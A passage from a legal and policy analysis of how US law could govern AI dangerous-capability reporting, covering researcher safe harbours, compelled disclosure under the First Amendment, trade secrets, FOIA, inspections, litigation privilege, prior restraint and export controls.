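One objection to a safe harbour is that criminals could pretend to be researchers. Klyman and colleagues answer that it would protect only research that followed strict rules, and that foreign adversaries will look for the flaws anyway. The second argument is stronger for software flaws than for weapons advice, because a company can repair a flaw after a researcher reports it, but nobody can recall a recipe for a pathogen once it is published. A safe harbour for dangerous-capability research should therefore require researchers to report hazardous results in confidence, and should not protect anyone who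 publishes them.

The 34 authors of *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) went beyond legal protection. As Farid Johnson of the Knight Institute explains, many researchers never report the flaws they find, or tell only one developer when several have the same problem. The paper proposes three remedies:

- Researchers would use standard flaw reports, so that companies could compare and act on them.
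- Companies would offer safe harbours to researchers who act in good faith.
- A central system would pass each report to every developer that might be affected.

Central coordination matters most for dangerous capabilities, because a method that gets weapons advice from one model may work on others. The office in charge would need to limit the damage from a leak by sending the most dangerous reports only to the developers concerned and protecting its archive at least as well as the developers protect their models.

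### How state bills treat security research

The state laws on frontier AI do little for outside researchers. disclose.io examined ten bills from seven states in August 2026, including the laws of California, New York, Illinois and Connecticut. None of the bills imposes liability on researchers or gives them a safe harbour.

The laws could still hurt security researchers indirectly. Developers must plan for the risk that their models contribute to cyberattacks, and a researcher's request can look just like a criminal's, so a cautious company may refuse both. This is an inference, as disclose.io acknowledges, and developers were already refusing such requests before the laws existed.

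The wording of a bill can affect whether authorised tests count as cyberattacks. A Michigan bill would require developers to plan for any cyberattack "assisted by" a model, with no explicit exception for tests the system's owner has agreed to. Connecticut's law defines a cyberattack as access without authorisation or beyond it, so an authorised test does not count. disclose.io wants other states to copy this definition and add a sentence saying the law does not require developers to restrict good-faith research on systems the user is allowed to test.

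Adding that sentence would have almost no downside, and it would give a company's lawyers something to cite when they allow such work. However, it would mainly protect people who use AI to test other systems. Anyone who wanted to test the model's own safeguards would still need the developer's permission or a proper safe harbour.

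## Legal limits: free speech, trade secrets, searches and secrecy law

Congress or a state could replace these voluntary arrangements with legal duties, but developers could challenge those duties in court, mostly on constitutional grounds. The First Amendment protects speech, the Fourth restricts searches, and the Fifth requires the government to pay for property it takes. Small differences in wording can determine whether courts uphold a disclosure law.

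### When a law can make a company speak

The First Amendment restricts laws that force people to speak as well as laws that silence them. Under strict scrutiny, the government must show that a law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it, and most laws fail. Commercial speech, roughly speech about a transaction, gets intermediate scrutiny, which requires a substantial interest and a reasonable fit between the law and its aim. The most lenient test comes from the Supreme Court's 1985 decision in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*.

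Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, but didn't mention that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require him to disclose that. Under that ruling, a state can make a business disclose uncontroversial facts about its own services if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't unduly burdensome. Some appeals courts have since accepted other aims, such as telling shoppers which country their meat comes from.

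*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) limited this test. California had required licensed pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Supreme Court held that *Zauderer* did not apply because the notice concerned the state's services rather than the centres' own, and because abortion is a controversial topic. The Court did not question the legality of long-accepted health and safety warnings.

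In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, applied strict scrutiny to two California reporting laws. The law in *X Corp. v. Bonta* required large social media companies to report whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation, which the judges thought forced companies to take positions on contested questions. The law in *NetChoice v. Bonta* required online businesses to assess how their services might harm children and report the risks to the state. California argued that the First Amendment did not apply to a confidential report, but the court disagreed, so confidentiality alone does not protect a law that requires companies to give opinions.

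### Facts, predictions and unreleased models

On 9 November 2026, the Ninth Circuit ruled on two Californian climate laws in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*. The court let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026). These emissions are facts about the company that matter to investors, and the judges compared reporting them to product warnings. But they held that a duty to report emissions by suppliers and customers was probably unconstitutional because it concerned other people's conduct.

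The court also ruled against a law requiring companies to report their financial risks from climate change. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the judges objected that companies would have to predict future legislation, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and assess how climate change should affect their plans. The panel was divided and the ruling is preliminary, so the case could still end differently.

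This reasoning could threaten the catastrophic-risk summaries that California's SB 53 requires, because a risk assessment is a prediction that depends partly on what customers and criminals will do. California could reply that the assessment concerns the developer's own product, much like a safety warning, and doesn't require an opinion on a political dispute. That reply is fairly strong, but a law requiring developers to disclose test results would be easier to defend than one requiring them to estimate how likely a catastrophe is.

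Another Californian law, AB 2013, requires developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data. xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law compelled speech and took its trade secrets. In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that he complained of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals". He also saw "a distinct possibility" that the company would eventually win, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026). xAI put its appeal to the Ninth Circuit on 18 November, and the court had not published a decision ten days later, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). The outcome will matter most for duties to publish, since AB 2013 involves no confidential reports.

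The best guide to how courts might treat confidential reporting requirements is the Ninth Circuit's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025). Oregon makes drug companies report prices, costs and the reasons for large price increases to a state agency, which publishes most of the information. The court upheld the law as a regulation of commercial speech. Two of the three judges also explained why they would usually treat required reports to government more leniently than required public statements. A company that files a report doesn't have to spread a message it disagrees with, and it can still tell the public something else. Stricter review would also mean that thousands of ordinary rules, including the duty to file a tax return, needed elaborate constitutional justification.

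That part of the opinion isn't binding, because Oregon's law passed even the stricter test the industry wanted. The third judge thought making companies explain their pricing went too far. The industry has asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, and in June 2026 the justices asked for the federal government's views, according to Law360's *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*.

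Findings about unreleased AI models might not count as commercial speech, a problem that emissions and drug prices don't pose. The *Stolfi* judges relied on the fact that the drugs were on sale, but nobody can buy a model that a developer is still testing. If the findings aren't commercial speech, a court could apply strict scrutiny unless it adopted the more lenient approach to government reports.

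Even so, a narrow notification duty might survive. Preventing mass deaths is surely a compelling interest, and a confidential report to one office is about as limited as a disclosure can be. The prospects of different duties probably look like this:

| What the law requires | Closest ruling | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
| The result of a specified test on a released model | Emissions from a company's own operations | Good |
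| The same result for an unreleased model, in confidence | Oregon's drug-price reports | Fairly good, but less settled |
| A published estimate of the chance of catastrophe | Climate-risk reports | Uncertain |
| A statement of which model answers are socially harmful | *X Corp.* and *NetChoice* | Poor |

A regulator that asked only for facts would miss the developer's interpretation of its tests, which the developer often understands better than anyone else. The regulator could invite the developer to add an interpretation without requiring one, or have government scientists write their own.

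### Trade secrets and the right to compensation

A trade secret is information that gives a company a competitive advantage because others don't have it. If the government publishes one, it may have to pay. The leading case is the US Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had given the EPA health, safety and environmental data in order to register its pesticides. It objected when Congress let the agency disclose the data and use it to assess other companies' products. The Court's answer depended on what the law had said when Monsanto submitted each piece of data:

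| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law said | Could disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | Nothing about confidentiality | No |
| From then until 30 September 1978 | EPA would keep data marked as trade secrets confidential | Yes |
| From 1 October 1978 | EPA could disclose health, safety and environmental data | No |

In the last period, Monsanto knew the conditions and chose to submit data in exchange for the right to sell its pesticides. Even for the middle period, the Court refused to block disclosure and left Monsanto to seek compensation. A legislature that wants to publish AI test results should therefore say so before developers submit them. If it promises confidentiality and later allows disclosure, taxpayers could owe a great deal for revealing a valuable training method.

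*Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002) shows that advance warning may not be enough. Massachusetts required tobacco companies to list the ingredients of each brand in order of quantity, and the state could publish the lists if it thought doing so might improve public health. The federal appeals court in Boston held that publishing the lists would be an unconstitutional taking. Publication would have destroyed the value of recipes the companies had long protected, and the state had little evidence that it would help smokers. Unlike the pesticide law, the Massachusetts law offered the companies no special benefit in return.

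*Stolfi*, by contrast, favors disclosure. Oregon can publish drug companies' trade secrets if the public interest requires it, and the Ninth Circuit regarded permission to sell in a highly regulated market as enough of a benefit. However, the court rejected only the claim that every possible disclosure would be a taking, so a company could still sue over a particular one. By December 2023, drug companies had claimed more than 10,500 trade secrets in their reports, and Oregon had published none of them despite its power to do so.

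In its petition, the industry also asks whether companies in highly regulated industries can expect their secrets to stay secret, according to SCOTUSblog's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. O'Day*. AI developers have a better claim to that expectation than drug companies, since they have faced little regulation and mostly need no licence. But much of what the public needs to know is probably not a trade secret. A rival gains little from learning that a model can help novices make a virus, but it could gain a lot from the prompts and training methods that revealed this. A law could require developers to publish such findings and still protect the confidentiality of the prompts and methods, much as chemical law separates health studies from manufacturing processes.

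### Protection from public-records requests

A confidential report to a federal agency can still become public, because the Freedom of Information Act requires agencies to release records to anyone who asks unless an exemption applies. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court made this exemption easier to use by dropping the requirement that a company show release would cause substantial competitive harm. Information now qualifies as confidential if the company keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. The Court left open whether the promise is necessary.

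Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act, which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information, fits a training method better than a dangerous finding, which might have no commercial value. Exemption 1 protects properly classified information, but an agency may receive a report before anyone has classified it. Exemption 3 offers the surest protection because it applies when another statute requires the agency to withhold the record. Any such statute enacted since 2009 must cite Exemption 3 explicitly, a requirement that a careless drafter could easily miss.

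The Freedom of Information Act's exemptions generally allow an agency to withhold records but don't require it to. A separate criminal law forbids officials to reveal trade secrets without authority, and a company can sue to stop a release. Neither safeguard would necessarily protect a hazardous result with no commercial value, so an AI law should directly forbid releasing such results. The ban should also cover copies the agency shares with states, because states have their own public-records laws. These limits wouldn't keep a report from Congress, because the Act's exemptions don't apply to congressional requests.

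### Inspections and the need for a warrant

The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that federal workplace inspectors needed a warrant if the owner refused to let them in. Such a warrant is easier to get than one in a criminal investigation, because inspectors don't need evidence that the company broke the law if they selected the company under a neutral plan, such as a yearly schedule. A judge can also issue the warrant without telling the company first, which would matter if a developer might delete its logs.

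Agencies can often get documents by subpoena, without entering the building. A court will generally enforce an administrative subpoena if the agency has authority to investigate the subject, the request is reasonably specific and the documents are relevant. The company must have a chance to object before it can be punished for refusing. In 2015 the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance because it let police demand hotel guest registers without giving hotels that chance. Companies cannot invoke the right against self-incrimination, which belongs only to individuals.

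Inspectors can enter businesses in closely regulated industries without a warrant if the government has a substantial interest, surprise inspections are necessary, and the statute limits the time, place and scope of inspections. In the hotel case, the Court said it had recognised only four such industries: selling alcohol, dealing in firearms, mining and running a vehicle scrapyard. A court would probably not add AI development to the list soon, since the industry has no long history of close supervision. But warrants and subpoenas should be adequate for most purposes, provided the law also requires developers to preserve their records.

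A duty to admit researchers who don't work for the government could also be challenged as a taking of property. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a Californian rule letting union organisers enter farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year, was a taking even though the visits were temporary. The Court distinguished ordinary health and safety inspections and access that a company grants in return for a licence. A law that let academics into a developer's offices would therefore be safer if they came as a regulator's appointed inspectors, or if access were a condition of a licence. Letting them query a model from a secure computer elsewhere might avoid the physical intrusion.

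### Reports that end up in lawsuits

A developer that runs an uplift trial also creates evidence. If a terrorist later used the model, victims' lawyers could ask for the trial's results to show that the company knew of the danger. A developer that never ran the trial could claim ignorance. A court might not accept that excuse, but a company's lawyers can more easily see the legal risk of having an alarming document than the legal risk of not testing.

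Other industries have dealt with this by limiting how people can use reports:

- **Railways.** Companies must report accidents to the federal government, but since 1910 nobody has been able to use those reports in a lawsuit for damages.
- **Aviation.** Pilots can report safety problems to a programme run by NASA, which removes their names. The aviation regulator normally waives penalties for an accidental violation if the pilot reports within ten days, but not for crimes or deliberate violations.
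- **Hospitals.** A 2005 law protects analyses of medical errors that hospitals send to approved safety organisations. It doesn't protect the patient's original medical record.

The hospital rule is the best model for AI. The report and the developer's discussion of it with the regulator would be privileged, but courts could still obtain the logs and test results, as they can medical records. Victims could still prove their case, but they would have to find the evidence themselves. Representative Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act takes roughly this approach to private lawsuits.

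This kind of privilege encourages reporting more than testing, because an alarming test result can still be used in court. Extending the privilege to results would remove that deterrent to testing, but victims might then have no way to show what the developer knew. Requiring a minimum set of tests is a better solution, because developers could not avoid bad results by choosing not to test.

Protection from the regulator should be narrower still. Otherwise, a company could report a violation to avoid punishment for it, as some may have done in the EPA's audit programme of the 1990s, where penalties had a cap. A reasonable rule would reduce the penalty for a company that reported promptly and honestly, but give no protection to one that reported late or ignored a known danger. The regulator would also need to keep the power to order repairs.

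### Secrecy and prior restraint

A law that forbids a developer or researcher to publish a finding faces a much harder test than one that requires a report. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that the First Amendment protects academic AI research and probably commercial research too, though perhaps less strongly. If the government classified such research to stop its publication, courts would treat this as a prior restraint and presume it unconstitutional unless the government showed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

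A working attack on encryption that banks still use might meet this test, and so might tested instructions for making a pandemic virus. A general improvement in how models learn probably would not, even if it eventually led to something dangerous. Secrecy law should therefore apply to particular results. The judge who stopped The Progressive from publishing its hydrogen bomb article in 1979 could at least rely on a statute written for nuclear weapons.

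The president's ordinary power to classify information doesn't fill this gap. Under the current executive order, officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces, commissions or controls. That excludes a mathematical method that a company finds with its own model and money. The government might classify its own copy of the company's report, but that would not clearly bind people who already knew the method. Mark and Scher say agencies would need new legislation to classify AI research, and consider the Atomic Energy Act a reasonable precedent for such a law.

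The government can secure secrecy more easily through contracts. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's promise to submit his writing for review and let the government take his profits, even though his book revealed no classified information. People who accept security clearances make similar promises. If researchers agreed to it, the clearance rule that the NSA reportedly drafted for cryptography research could therefore silence many of them without a court considering a prior restraint. The government would have a weaker legal case if it threatened to shut down their work unless they signed.

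### Export rules and foreign researchers

Export law can restrict conversations inside the United States. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign citizen there counts as an export to that person's country and may require a licence. Permanent residents are exempt, but many AI researchers are in the country on temporary visas. The controls cover some technology for producing dangerous pathogens and for breaking encryption. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule adding the weights of the most powerful unpublished models, but in May it announced that it would rescind the rule.

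An access duty could require a developer to show a foreign researcher something that export law forbids it to share. The same conflict could arise if an American developer sent detailed results to the EU's AI Office. Export law mostly exempts information that is already public and fundamental research that scientists intend to publish freely. But a university researcher who agrees to let a regulator remove dangerous details before publication can lose the research exemption while that restriction lasts. An AI law should specify whether the access duty or export law prevails, and create a quick export licence for vetted researchers.

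Export controls can also act as a prior restraint. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged rules that required a licence to publish his encryption program. As Mark and Scher recount, a district court agreed that the program was speech and that the licence rule restrained it. The government later loosened its rules and the dispute ended without a binding precedent, so nobody can be sure how a court would treat a licence requirement for publishing a new attack on encryption.

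### Conditions on funding, contracts and licences

The government can avoid some of these problems by attaching conditions to something a company wants. Defence contractors, for example, must report certain cyberattacks within 72 hours and preserve copies of the affected systems for 90 days. A similar clause could require AI developers with federal contracts to report dangerous findings about the models they supply. Such a clause would be harder to justify for models the government doesn't use. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not require groups to adopt its opposition to prostitution in return for money to fight HIV, because the condition went beyond the funded programme.

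A licence would give the government more leverage because every company would need one. It would supply the benefit the Court relied on in *Monsanto*, and could make inspections a condition of doing business. It would also let officials block a model's release, and developers might call that a prior restraint too. Mark and Scher expect courts to allow such a scheme if Congress authorises it and it gives developers adequate procedural protection.

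US policy on dual-use biological research shows how far funding conditions reach. Dual-use research, such as an experiment that makes a virus spread more easily, has a legitimate purpose, but someone could misuse it to cause serious harm. A 2014 policy required institutions to review certain experiments with 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins and to plan how to reduce the risks. It applied to any institution that received federal money for life-science research, even for experiments the institution paid for itself. It did not apply to companies that received no federal money for life-science research.

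The limits became clear in 2022, when researchers at Boston University combined parts of two strains of the COVID-19 virus and tested the result on mice. The National Institutes of Health asked why the university had not told it in advance. The university replied that it had paid for the experiment itself and had no duty to notify the agency. The university's safety committee and the city's health authorities had approved the work, but the federal government learned about it from the published results.

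The government issued a broader policy in May 2024, which took effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding dangerous experiments of this type and gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy. The office missed that deadline. The order also asked for a strategy on research without federal funding, including proposals for new laws where the government lacked authority. Existing law requires private laboratories to register and accept inspections if they hold certain pathogens, but it regulates the organisms more than the knowledge researchers gain from them.

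Funding conditions would be even weaker for AI, because frontier developers pay for most of their research with private money. A developer could keep its findings secret by refusing federal contracts, and those with the most to hide would be the most likely to refuse. Contract clauses could take effect sooner than a statute and would give officials practice in handling reports, but only a statute could bind every developer.
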